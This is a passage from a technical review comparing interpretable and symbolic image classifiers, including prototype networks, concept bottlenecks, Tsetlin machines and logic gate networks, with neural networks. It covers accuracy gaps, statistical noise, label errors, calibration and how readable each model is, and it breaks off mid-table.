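An early hybrid compares an image with a few learned examples. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) compress each MNIST digit to 40 numbers with a convolutional encoder. The network measures the squared distance d between these numbers and each of 15 prototypes, and calculates a score for each class k:

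score_k = w_k1 d_1 + w_k2 d_2 + … + w_k15 d_15

A decoder turns the prototypes back into pictures, most of which look like clear handwritten digits. For the prototype that looks like a 4, the weight for the class "four" is −21.75, so a distance of 1 from this prototype lowers the score for "four" by 21.75, and a distance of 0.1 lowers it by about 2.2.

Training minimises the sum of four terms: the classification error, the difference between each image and its decoded copy, the distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, and the distance from each training image to the nearest prototype. The third term makes the prototypes look realistic, and the fourth spreads them out so that every training image has one nearby.

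The network scored 99.22% on MNIST, against 99.23% for a similar CNN without the decoder and prototypes, a difference of one image. It also got one fewer image right on a set of 154 pictures of cars. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 89.95%, within the range of 87.6 to 92.5% for CNNs of similar complexity.

The pictures can mislead, though. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for "two", −4.82 for "seven" and −4.14 for "eight", so distance from it counts more against sevens and eights than against twos. A person can see which prototypes an image was close to, but the encoder determines what counts as close. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their network only partially reveals how it classifies an image.

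Newer prototype networks usually compare parts of an image, such as a bird's wing, and researchers test them on harder datasets. *ProtoSolo* (2025) shortens explanations by basing each decision on a single prototype, and matches the accuracy of other interpretable methods on images of birds and cars. *OPAL* (2026) reports that adding prototypes to ordinary CNNs maintained or improved accuracy in 39 of 45 tests, by 2.94 points on average. Researchers often start from a CNN pretrained on other images, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so the features remain opaque even when the comparison is clear.

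### FLINT: a network and its interpreter

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduced FLINT, which trains two models together. The predictor is an ordinary neural network. The interpreter converts signals from the predictor's hidden layers into a small number of attributes (36 for CIFAR-10) and predicts a class from a weighted sum of them. Extra terms in the training loss penalize the interpreter for disagreeing with the predictor and for using many attributes per image.

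| | Plain network | FLINT predictor | FLINT interpreter | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% |

If the predictor makes the decisions, the interpreter only explains them, and on CIFAR-10 its class differs from the predictor's for 6.8% of the images. Rudin criticised explanations of black boxes for this weakness. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness and suggest using the interpreter to make decisions where complete faithfulness matters. The relevant accuracy gap is then between the interpreter and the plain network, which is 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Fashion-MNIST.

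The plain network is also a weak baseline. Its design was based on ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN that scores about 95% on CIFAR-10 in other studies, so we can't tell from FLINT's small gap on that dataset whether the method would come close to a well-trained network's accuracy.

The attributes have no names, so the researchers work out what each one detects by looking at the images that activate it most and using a program to exaggerate whatever it responds to. One CIFAR-10 attribute seems to detect wheels on cars and trucks. In a survey about simple drawings, 20 people judged whether written descriptions of attributes fit such pictures. They agreed with correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and rejected wrong ones 83.7%. People can therefore recognise many attributes, but only through a separate explanation made afterwards.

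### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) has the smallest accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10. It turns the last layer of a trained network into a decision tree. This layer has one list of weights for each class. The method groups classes with similar weights, so cat and dog might share a branch, and keeps merging groups until all ten classes form one tree. Each branching point uses the average of the weights below it.

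At each branching point, the program scores every branch by multiplying the image's features by the branch's weights and adding up the products. Softmax, the formula that logic gate networks use to blend gates, turns these scores into probabilities. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the first decision gives animals 0.55 and vehicles 0.45. If the animal branch is split evenly between cat and dog, each gets 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If the vehicle branch gives ship 0.95, ship gets 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43 and wins. The tree can therefore recover from an uncertain mistake near the top, but the winning path then includes a step where "animal" had the higher probability.

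After building the tree, the researchers retrained the network where they could, with an added penalty for errors in the path probabilities. If they could not reproduce the original network's accuracy, they fine-tuned the existing network instead.

| | Network | Neural-backed tree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.97% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% |
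| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |

A tree for ten classes with two-way branches has only nine branching points, few enough for anyone to read. But each decision depends on the network's features, and the names of the branches are guesses. The program names each branch after the most specific category shared by all the classes below it in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning. Wan and colleagues tested the names on classes that the network had never seen. For instance, a turtle should go to "animal" instead of "vehicle". The tree got this decision right for only 74.79% of the images, though that was better than the original network's 66.08%.

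### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, go further by giving the features names in advance. The network first scores an image for concepts such as "beak" or "legs", and the last step uses only these scores. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Many recent ones use CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers. The score for a concept is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

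score = (image · text) / (length of image × length of text)

On CIFAR-10, concept bottleneck models can now be about as accurate as an ordinary 18-layer CNN. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports 94.6% for a model with 138 concepts. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model was more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features. Both models benefit from large networks pretrained on far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, an advantage the symbolic learners didn't have. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), however, the ordinary linear classifier was the most accurate on every dataset when each concept model used about 30 concepts per class.

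A model may score highly without using its concepts as named. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, describe information leakage, in which concept scores carry information that the concepts' names don't cover. They argue that a weighted sum of the scores encourages leakage, because correlated concepts compensate for each other and irrelevant ones enter the model. Using many concepts also encourages leakage, and one earlier model used an average of about 50 for each CIFAR-10 class, which they consider hardly explainable.

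Their own model replaces each concept's single weight with a learned curve, so a concept can, for example, matter only above a certain score. In their experiments, it outperformed weighted sums limited to a few concepts. *Clarity* (2026) finds that concept models with similar accuracy differ widely in how many concepts they use and how well their concept scores match the images, so accuracy alone can't show whether the readable step is trustworthy.

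### Inspecting and correcting the final step

Supporters of hybrids can reply that people don't need to understand every feature to catch a bad decision. If a concept model calls a bird an airplane because "metal wings" scored too high, a person who sees the photograph can lower that score and let the model recalculate. An ordinary network can't be corrected this way because its features have no names. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a program that lets users contribute rules by writing a decision tree, which it converts exactly into a neural network that can learn further.

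Bénard and colleagues also make individual decisions easier to check. For each image, their program finds a small set of concepts whose scores guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other concepts' scores are. A person can then concentrate on those few scores.

The surveys in Wan and colleagues' study give weaker support to this reply. In one, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's decisions and in 87 with saliency maps. Random guessing would give about 200, so the tree's advantage over chance is much smaller than the nearly threefold improvement over saliency maps that Wan and colleagues report. The survey hid the tree's last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur, so people might do better with the full path.

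In another survey, people classified very blurry images using predictions from the tree and the original network, which always disagreed. They followed the tree in 52% of responses, although the tree and the network were each right for only 30% of the images. The researchers count this as increased trust, but it is a safety concern because the readable explanation made people more willing to accept answers that were mostly wrong.

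Correcting a concept score also fixes only one decision. If the network gives "wheels" a high score for a photograph of a frog, a person can override the score, but the same error could recur on images that nobody checks. Finding the cause requires examining the network, which may have responded to a round shadow or to a road in the background.

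## What an accuracy gap does and does not measure

The gap between algebraic machine learning and a neural network on CIFAR-10 is 1 or 44 percentage points, depending on which network is the baseline. The table below lists each method's best scores, with the baseline's scores in brackets where the same study reports them.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
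| Algebraic, fewest misses | 97.63% (98.46%) | 87.27% (89.52%) | 48.56% (54.58%) | best of 360 MLPs |
| Algebraic, with readout | 98.43% (98.46%) | 89.47% (89.52%) | 53.60% (54.58%) | best of 360 MLPs |
| Tsetlin machines | 99.40% (99.56%) | 94.68% | 82.8% | 18-layer CNN |
| Logic gate networks | 99.38% (99.33%) | 87.41% (89.01%) | 86.29% (86.28%) | older gate network; MLP; network with weights of +1 or −1 |
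| Rule lists (FOIL) | 94.3% | 84.6% | | |
| Neural-backed trees | | | 97.55% (97.62%) | same network without the tree |
| Best ordinary network in these studies | 99.56% | 92.5% | 97.62% | |

The networks in the last row are good but not the best. Larger ones exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, for example, so the gap between the symbolic learners and the best neural networks is wider than the table shows.

### Which network to compare with

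Martin-Maroto and colleagues chose MLPs as their baseline because MLPs, like the algebraic method, are "free of image-specific biases". If the algebraic method lost to a CNN, the result would not show whether algebra is a poor basis for learning or the method only lacked the CNN's built-in assumptions about images. Méndez and colleagues note that the same algebraic encoding works on photographs and on tables of measurements, while CNNs are designed for images and XGBoost for tables.

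The algebraic model with the readout is 0.98 points behind the best MLP on CIFAR-10 and 44 points behind the best network in the table. The small gap is evidence that algebraic learning works about as well as gradient descent when neither uses prior knowledge of images. But premise 3 of the substitution argument is about the network that people would otherwise use. People who need to classify photographs would not use an MLP, because they have no reason to avoid networks that use such knowledge.

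An MLP can also achieve more than 54.58%. In the 2022 study of logic gate networks, an MLP trained to imitate a CNN scored 74.3% on CIFAR-10. Its knowledge of images came from the CNN, but its score shows that an MLP can represent a far better classifier than the best of the 360 in the search.

Petersen and colleagues chose the baselines for their logic gate networks by hardware cost. Their 61-million-gate network beats every network in their comparison that needs fewer than 4 billion gates. The comparison also includes a simplified neural network that scores 88.60% with 4.09 billion gates and another that scores about 91% with 87.4 billion, some 1,400 times as many as theirs. Because every gate adds to a chip's cost, this is a sensible way to compare designs for small devices, but it is no reason to prefer a gate network where an ordinary CNN would fit.

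### Differences that could be due to chance

Test accuracy is an estimate based on a sample, and another 10,000 images would give a slightly different figure. If a model classifies a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of the gap between two models is

SE_gap = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

If two models were equally accurate in the long run, the measured gap would exceed one standard error about a third of the time and two standard errors about 5% of the time.

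On MNIST, the algebraic model with the readout scored 98.43% and the best MLP scored 98.46%, a gap of 0.03 points, or three images. The standard error of the algebraic model's score is √(0.9843 × 0.0157 / 10,000) = 0.0012, or 0.12 points. The MLP's is nearly the same, so the standard error of the gap is 0.17 points.

For CIFAR-10, Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested on only 5,000 images, because they used another 5,000 to choose among the MLPs. That raises the standard error of the gap to one full point:

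| | Gap with readout | Standard error | Gap without readout | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 1.00 |

With the readout, chance could easily produce each of the gaps. The results are therefore compatible with a tie, but on CIFAR-10 also with a real gap of two or three points. Without the readout, the gaps are four to six standard errors wide. If there were no real difference, a gap as wide as the one on CIFAR-10 would occur less than once in a hundred million tests.

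The two models classified the same images, and both tend to get the difficult ones wrong, but the formula for the gap's standard error treats them as if they had classified different images. If researchers know which images each model got wrong, they can calculate a more precise standard error, roughly √(b + c) / n, where b is the number of images that only the first model got wrong and c is the number that only the second got wrong. On CIFAR-10 the algebraic model made 2,320 errors and the MLP 2,271. If they had 2,000 errors in common, b + c would be 320 + 271 = 591 and the standard error would be 0.49 points. The gap of 0.98 points would then be two standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the MLP is better. With 1,500 errors in common, the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. Readers can't work out the overlap from the two accuracies, so it would help if researchers also published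 each model's answer for every image.

Chance can produce larger accuracy gaps on small test sets. Martin-Maroto and colleagues also tested their method on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 624 test images. The best MLP beat the algebraic model there by 1.76 points, less than the standard error of 1.9. On OrganCMNIST, a set of medical scans with 8,216 test images, the algebraic model won by 10.3 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Chance can't explain that lead, but a weak baseline could, as it probably did for the skin-lesion images.

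Training adds a second source of chance, because most of these methods start from random settings. Petersen and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST network several times and found an average accuracy of 98.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. The network they reported scored 98.46%, and they chose it by testing the candidates on 10,000 images held back from the training set. Their largest network varied by only 0.06 points. On CIFAR-10, *LILogic Net* reports standard deviations of up to 0.3 points over five runs. The original Tsetlin machine varied less, with the middle 90% of Granmo's 50 MNIST runs scoring between 98.1% and 98.3%.

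Averaging over several runs reduces only this second kind of error. Every run uses the same test images, so if those images happen to suit a method, the average will be too high as well. The algebraic results come from a single model per dataset, so how much they would vary between runs is unknown.

By these standards, several reported improvements in accuracy are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Wang and colleagues report 99.38% on MNIST, against 99.33% for the older gate network. The difference is five images, or 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.11 points. Their stronger result is that the new network uses only about a twentieth as many gates.

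### Percentage points and error ratios

A gap in percentage points is the number of extra errors per 100 images. Dividing one model's error rate by the other's gives a different picture:

error ratio = (100% − learner's accuracy) / (100% − baseline's accuracy)

| Comparison | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic without readout and best MLP, MNIST | 0.83 | 1.54 |
| Algebraic without readout and best MLP, CIFAR-10 | 6.02 | 1.13 |
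| Convolutional Tsetlin machine and 18-layer CNN, MNIST | 0.23 | 1.52 |
| Best Tsetlin composite and WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| Best logic gate network and WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| Neural-backed tree and WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 1.03 |

In the first two rows, which dataset is worse for the algebraic model depends on the measure. Its gap to the MLP in points is seven times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. But the error ratio is higher on MNIST, where the algebraic model makes 54% more errors than the MLP, compared with 13% more on CIFAR-10. The MLP makes so many errors on CIFAR-10 that six extra points hardly change the ratio.

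Percentage points are the better measure for estimating how many more mistakes a switch would cause. If a post office sorts a million digits a day, a gap of 0.23 points means 2,300 more errors a day, whatever the ratio of error rates. The ratio is more useful for judging how far a method is from a strict target. A learner with an error rate of 17.2% trails the WideResNet by 14.8 points and would have to eliminate six of every seven errors to match it.

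The ratio of two models' error counts is unreliable when errors are rare. On MNIST, the 18-layer CNN made 44 errors and the Tsetlin machine averaged 67 over its last 100 epochs. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 1.52 runs from about 1.0 to 2.2, so the Tsetlin machine's true error rate could be anywhere from about the same as the CNN's to more than twice as high.

### Peak scores, tuning and augmented images

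Two researchers can train the same model on the same data and honestly report different accuracies, partly because test accuracy goes up and down during training. Suppose a model's real accuracy stays at 90% while its measured accuracy varies from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If these variations are independent, the best of 100 epochs will typically score about 90.5%. In the 2019 Tsetlin comparison, reporting the best epoch instead of the average of the last 100 narrowed the gap to the 18-layer CNN on Fashion-MNIST from 0.82 to 0.50 points.

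Reading the accuracy after the last epoch avoids this bias but can understate a model's accuracy. Thambawita and colleagues applied this rule to all the software libraries they compared. One library reached 97.5% on MNIST within six epochs but finished at 10.49%, about the same as random guessing. By default, that library restores the model from its best epoch, but the rules of the comparison required switching this off. A user would have stopped training earlier, both in this case and with another library that peaked near 88% on film reviews in every run but finished at 81.27% on average.

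The best solution is to choose the epoch using validation images. Thambawita and colleagues did this in a separate MNIST experiment, holding back 10,000 training images. Using the last epoch instead changed accuracy by at most 0.19 points for convolutional machines, but lowered it by up to 1.72 points for ordinary machines, and by more when these updated only after every 1,024 images. The choice of epoch therefore matters little for the best Tsetlin results on MNIST, but it could easily reverse a close comparison involving a less stable method.

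The epoch at which accuracy is measured can affect which settings look best. In *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025), the settings Hnilov calls optimal gave 90.68% on film reviews after 200 epochs. A version with one setting deliberately ten times too high reached 91.80% after 15 epochs, the highest score of all, but its accuracy then declined.

Researchers also differ in how hard they search for good settings. They may try 360 networks for the baseline or adjust their own method by hand for years, and either effort favors the method that receives it. Even a thorough search may fail when data are scarce. In one of Méndez and colleagues' tests, on a dataset about automated theorem proving with 100 training examples, the XGBoost settings that cross-validation picked had a macro-F1 of 0.278. The average of all 200 settings they tried was 0.284, and the best reached 0.314. Picking settings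 at random would have done slightly better on average, and the chosen baseline understated what XGBoost could do.

A baseline can also score lower when other researchers rebuild it. Park and colleagues report that their method raised the MNIST accuracy of a convolutional gate network from 98.55% to 99.10%, but the 2024 network that introduced this design had already scored 99.35%. Their comparison is still useful for testing their idea, since the two versions they compared differ only in how they use their kernels.

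Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can give a learner a further advantage. A mirrored sneaker is still a sneaker, so the copies supply information about images that the original pixels don't, much as a CNN's design does. The highest Tsetlin score on Fashion-MNIST, Hnilov's 94.68%, comes from a machine trained on flipped, slightly rotated and zoomed copies.

Hnilov also changed how clauses vote. Instead of being all-or-nothing, a fuzzy clause starts with one vote per literal, up to a fixed limit, and loses a vote for each false one. With a limit of 50, for example, a clause with 20 literals still casts 10 votes if 10 of them are false. This makes clauses much more flexible, so the machine needs fewer of them:

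| Clauses per class | Augmented images | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 92.18% |
| 20 | no | 93.19% |
| 8,000 | yes | 94.68% |

The last step added 1.49 points, but it changed both the number of clauses and the training images, so the table doesn't show how much augmentation contributed. All three versions also used hand-designed edge detectors. Hnilov mentions no validation set for this dataset, and each version had its own settings, so the scores may be slightly too high.

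At 94.68%, this machine is more accurate than any ordinary network in the first table, and the results of the two simpler versions suggest that most of that accuracy doesn't depend on augmentation. Hnilov writes that it outperforms "complex neural network architectures", citing another paper's result for Inception-v3, a deep CNN. But nobody trained that CNN on the same augmented images in the same study, so it is still unknown whether the machine beats a well-trained CNN.

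### Wrong labels

Some test images have the wrong label, so a perfect classifier would score less than 100%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such images in ten well-known datasets. They trained a model to predict each image's label without seeing that label, and flagged the images where the model strongly favoured another class. They then showed every flagged image from MNIST and CIFAR-10 to five people, and counted the original label as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

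| | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Clear alternative label | No majority for any label | Neither suggested label fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 | 32 | 4 |

The confirmed errors make up 0.15% of MNIST's test images and 0.54% of CIFAR-10's. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the images that the model didn't flag. Northcutt and colleagues did not study Fashion-MNIST.

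On CIFAR-10, wrong labels can't account for the gaps between symbolic learners and good CNNs. Even if the WideResNet matched all 54 doubtful labels and the best logic gate network matched none, removing those images would narrow the 11.3-point gap by only about half a point.

Doubtful labels matter more on MNIST. The 18-layer CNN made 44 errors there, but up to 15 of them could be sensible classifications that were marked wrong because of the label. The best Tsetlin machine made 60 errors and the best logic gate network made 62. The gap between the Tsetlin machine and the CNN is 16 images, which is about the number with doubtful labels.

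Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Labelling mistakes are often systematic, so a powerful model can learn them from the training set and get credit for repeating them on the test set. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of models on CIFAR-10. But if the share of mislabelled images were five percentage points higher, VGG-11, an 11-layer CNN, would beat the 19-layer VGG-19 on corrected labels.

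A simpler model might therefore work better on badly labelled data, and this could help some symbolic learners. However, Northcutt and colleagues compared only neural networks, and a symbolic learner isn't necessarily less able to memorise mistakes. Algebraic machine learning trains until it makes no errors on the training set, so it has to fit the wrong labels too.

### Why MNIST can no longer separate the best methods

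The gap of 0.16 points between the best Tsetlin machine and the 18-layer CNN on MNIST has a standard error of 0.10 points, so it could well be due to chance. Adding the 50,000 test images that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed would reduce the standard error to 0.04 points, small enough to detect a gap of this size, although wrong labels would still make the result less clear.

More seriously, MNIST scores hardly predict how a method will do on photographs. The best Tsetlin machine and the algebraic model with the readout are about one point apart on MNIST, but 29 points apart on CIFAR-10. The two Tsetlin scores come from different machines, so the comparison isn't exact, but that can't explain such a large contrast. Granmo acknowledged in 2023 that Tsetlin machines did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but struggled on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding specialists raised accuracy by two points on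 Fashion-MNIST and twelve on CIFAR-10, so testing only on Fashion-MNIST would have missed most of the benefit.

CIFAR-10, by contrast, is too hard for some methods. The algebraic model gets almost half the images wrong, so its score shows that it has learned something but not that it is usable. Fashion-MNIST is between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in difficulty and still separates the methods fairly well, with best scores ranging from 84.6% for rule lists to 94.68% for Tsetlin machines.

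### Knowing when an answer is reliable

A model that flags its doubtful answers can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't, because a person can check the flagged answers. Test accuracy doesn't measure this. For example, the algebraic model's 97.63% accuracy on MNIST covers both the 70% of images that passed the strict subset test and those the model guessed by counting misses. A user who could pass the guesses on to a person would want to know the accuracy on the 70% alone, which can't be determined from the overall figure.

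Many models instead attach a confidence to each answer. If a model is well calibrated, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂/n) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

Here n₁ is the number of predictions in the first group, n is the total, and an ECE of 0 is perfect.

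Tsetlin machines of almost equal accuracy can differ widely in calibration. When Shende and colleagues replaced the standard feedback rule with cross entropy, accuracy hardly changed, but the expected calibration error, averaged over the classes, fell from 0.0263 to 0.0047 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.0056 to 0.0016 on MNIST.

The version with the best predictions can also be the worst calibrated. On the 40 face attributes of CelebA, the loss designed for rare labels gave the highest macro-F1, 63.9%, but an ECE of 0.180, compared with 58.5% and 0.030 for cross entropy. A user who wanted to find as many rare attributes as possible would choose the loss for rare labels, but cross entropy would be better for deciding which answers to check.

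The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard rule, because its vote sums were never meant to be probabilities and Shende and colleagues turned them into confidences with a simple formula. Rescaling them using validation images might have removed much of the error. The study also included no neural network, so it doesn't show whether symbolic learners are better or worse calibrated than CNNs.

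### Noisy, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Test images come from the same source as training images, but the images a model processes in use may not. A hospital may buy a new scanner, or a camera lens may get dirty. Martin-Maroto and colleagues state that their estimate of how often an atom will wrongly reject an image holds only if training and test images follow the same distribution.

Hnilov directly compares symbolic and neural learners on noisy data, though the data are Amazon sales records instead of images. The learners predict how satisfied a customer will be with a product. Three of them are Tsetlin machines: an ordinary one, Hnilov's fuzzy version, and a graph version that can represent links between customers and products. The fourth is a graph convolutional network, the neural counterpart of the graph Tsetlin machine.

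| Share of noise | Ordinary Tsetlin | Graph neural network | Graph Tsetlin | Fuzzy Tsetlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 76.64% | 99.07% | 98.63% | 99.64% |
| 5% | 64.00% | 84.84% | 94.67% | 96.01% |
| 10% | 49.35% | 70.87% | 89.86% | 91.56% |
| 20% | 20.12% | 66.23% | 78.17% | 85.22% |

With very little noise, the neural network and the two newer Tsetlin machines are within about one point of each other. At 20% noise, the fuzzy machine is 19 points ahead of the network. Tests on nearly clean data alone would not have shown this gap.

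The ordinary Tsetlin machine does worse than the network at every level of noise, by 46 points at the highest level, so a model made of rules is not automatically more robust. This is plausibly because of how its clauses vote. If noise makes each literal false with a probability of 5%, a clause with 20 literals stays intact 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time and otherwise loses its whole vote. A fuzzy clause of the same length, with a limit of at least 20, loses one vote out of 20 on average.

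Hnilov doesn't describe tuning the neural network and took at least some of the competing scores from earlier work, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Hnilov also leaves tests on other noisy datasets to future research.

When Brändle and colleagues reduced the Fashion-MNIST test images to pure black and white, the best MLP lost ten points of accuracy. This is a small piece of evidence, and it doesn't show how accurate neural networks or symbolic learners would be on images with blur, poor lighting or an unusual camera angle.

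The scores in the first table don't cover adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake. Booleanisation could make a model more or less vulnerable to them. With a single threshold at 128, darkening a pixel from 250 to 200 has no effect, but darkening one from 129 to 127 flips an input. On MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, small changes would flip few inputs. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, and methods that use eight or more thresholds per colour put many pixels near a threshold.

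Models made of logic gates can be formally verified as an alternative to testing, by proving that no alteration of a certain kind can change the answer. In their review of related work, Petersen and colleagues describe truth table networks, which are built by training a CNN and converting it into gates, and report that the resulting circuits can be verified efficiently. The larger of the two truth table networks in their CIFAR-10 comparison scored 70.75% with 189 million gates. Such a proof covers every image within the stated limits, including untested ones, but does not cover alterations outside those limits.

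## Whether people can read and check the accurate symbolic models

The substitution argument assumes that people can find faults in a model they can read (premise 1) and that symbolic learners produce readable models (premise 2). Both premises are plausible for a model with a few rules. But the most accurate symbolic image classifiers have thousands or millions of parts, and a person who understands every part may still be unable to predict how the model will classify a given picture. Computers can prove some useful facts about models that nobody can read, but so far the proofs cover only small models, and those that classify photographs are inaccurate.

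### Three kinds of transparency

Researchers often call a model transparent without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three meanings:

- Simulatability: a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. One node of a decision tree, for example, might stand for patients whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150.
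- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always arrives at the same solution.

Decomposability can be enough to catch a fault. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they were treated more aggressively. Test accuracy can't reveal the problem if the test patients received the same treatment. But a doctor who saw that part of the model would know not to use the model to decide who needs urgent care. This is the strongest kind of case for premise 1, and it depends on the input having a name and the reader knowing something about it.

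Lipton argues that rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Some researchers therefore limit a model's size in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of decision trees so that a person can work through them step by step. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) instead measured how often people correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

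### Running four models by hand

The table gives the estimated time a person would need to classify one input with pencil and paper, working without a break at one simple step per second.

| Model | Parts | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR rule | 4 clauses | up to 8 | 8 seconds |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine, MNIST | 2,500 clauses | up to 902,500 | 250 hours |
| Algebraic model, MNIST | about 12,000 atoms | up to 107,000 | 30 hours |
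| Logic gate network, CIFAR-10 | 61 million gates | 61 million | nearly 2 years |

Shende and colleagues trained the Tsetlin machine to 98.5% accuracy. To check it, a person would have to compare each clause with up to 361 patches of the image.

The size of the algebraic model is a rough estimate, which assumes that the other nine digits need as many atoms as "seven". When Martin-Maroto and colleagues checked images of other digits against "seven", an average of 1,192 atoms failed to match, so the model has at least that many atoms for this digit. Most atoms contain about ten constants, one for the class and about nine for pixel values.

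An MLP with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which scores about 97% on MNIST, needs 79,400 multiplications per image. Doing these at the same pace would take 22 hours, less than for either symbolic MNIST model. The real difference may be smaller, because multiplying decimals is slower than looking up pixels. Even so, Lipton's remark about compact neural networks applies.

Reading a model and calculating one of its decisions can take different amounts of work. A decision tree follows only one path for each decision, so the calculation is much shorter than the model. In convolutional models the calculation is longer than the model, because the same parts are reused at many positions. The gate network reuses each small tree of gates in this way, and the count of 61 million includes every copy. Someone who only wanted to read the network would have fewer distinct gates to read, but still far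 too many.

The models do better on decomposability. A convolutional clause means something like "somewhere in the upper left, these pixels are bright and those are dark", which is easy to understand. An atom for "seven" requires the image to have at least one of about nine pixel values. This requirement is just as clear, but hardly anyone has an intuition about whether sevens should meet it. An AND gate in the gate network is simple, but its inputs usually aren't. Petersen and colleagues built the network with 23 layers of logic and mostly random wiring, so a gate in the middle combines two signals that have no names. Beyond the first few gates, the network therefore fails Lipton's test of decomposability.

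Algebraic machine learning does best on algorithmic transparency because it has theorems about which statements a model makes true. Logic gate networks have no such advantage over neural networks, because both learn by gradient descent. But the theorems don't show what a particular model has learned. Martin-Maroto and colleagues say only that the method's ability to find underlying rules "suggests a potential for model transparency and explainability".

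### Why readable parts do not add up

Suppose someone reads a Tsetlin clause and finds that it votes for "seven" whenever there is a bright speck in one corner. This fault doesn't change the prediction on images where "seven" leads or trails by 300 votes, but it decides the prediction where the margin is one vote. The reader can't judge how much the fault matters without knowing how the other clauses vote on the same images. Shende and colleagues acknowledge that individual clauses can't explain a prediction unless people also consider how they interact. In their machine, all ten digits share the clauses, and each clause has a separate weight for each digit, so it can support a three and oppose an eight at the same time.

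General surveys of explainable AI make the same point. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a person can't work out a model's decision by thought alone if the model has a very large number of rules, even simple ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that a model with understandable parts is simulatable only if a person can reason about the whole model.

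Most steps that made symbolic learners more accurate also made them harder to read. The algebraic model needed a weighted readout, and the best Tsetlin and gate-network results on CIFAR-10 needed millions of parts. Nössig and colleagues stopped at 20 rules for each group of similar images, partly because more rules would be harder to understand. Their rule lists are among the least accurate models in the comparison.

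Engineered features are a less clear case. Lipton says decomposability rules out models with highly engineered inputs, and a histogram of brightness gradients is harder to picture than a dark pixel. But a reader may learn more from "there is a horizontal edge here" than from the values of six separate pixels.

Truth-table networks show the conflict between accuracy and readability most directly. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues build a convolutional network from small filters, each with only a few true-or-false inputs. The filters contain ordinary weights and learn by gradient descent. After training, a program tries every possible input to a filter, writes down the answers, and converts them into a logical formula. One example filter has 20 weights and four inputs, and its whole behaviour reduces to a single rule:

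x3 AND NOT x0 AND NOT x1 AND NOT x2

A filter with n inputs has a table of 2ⁿ rows. On CIFAR-10, longer tables gave higher accuracy:

| Inputs per filter | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
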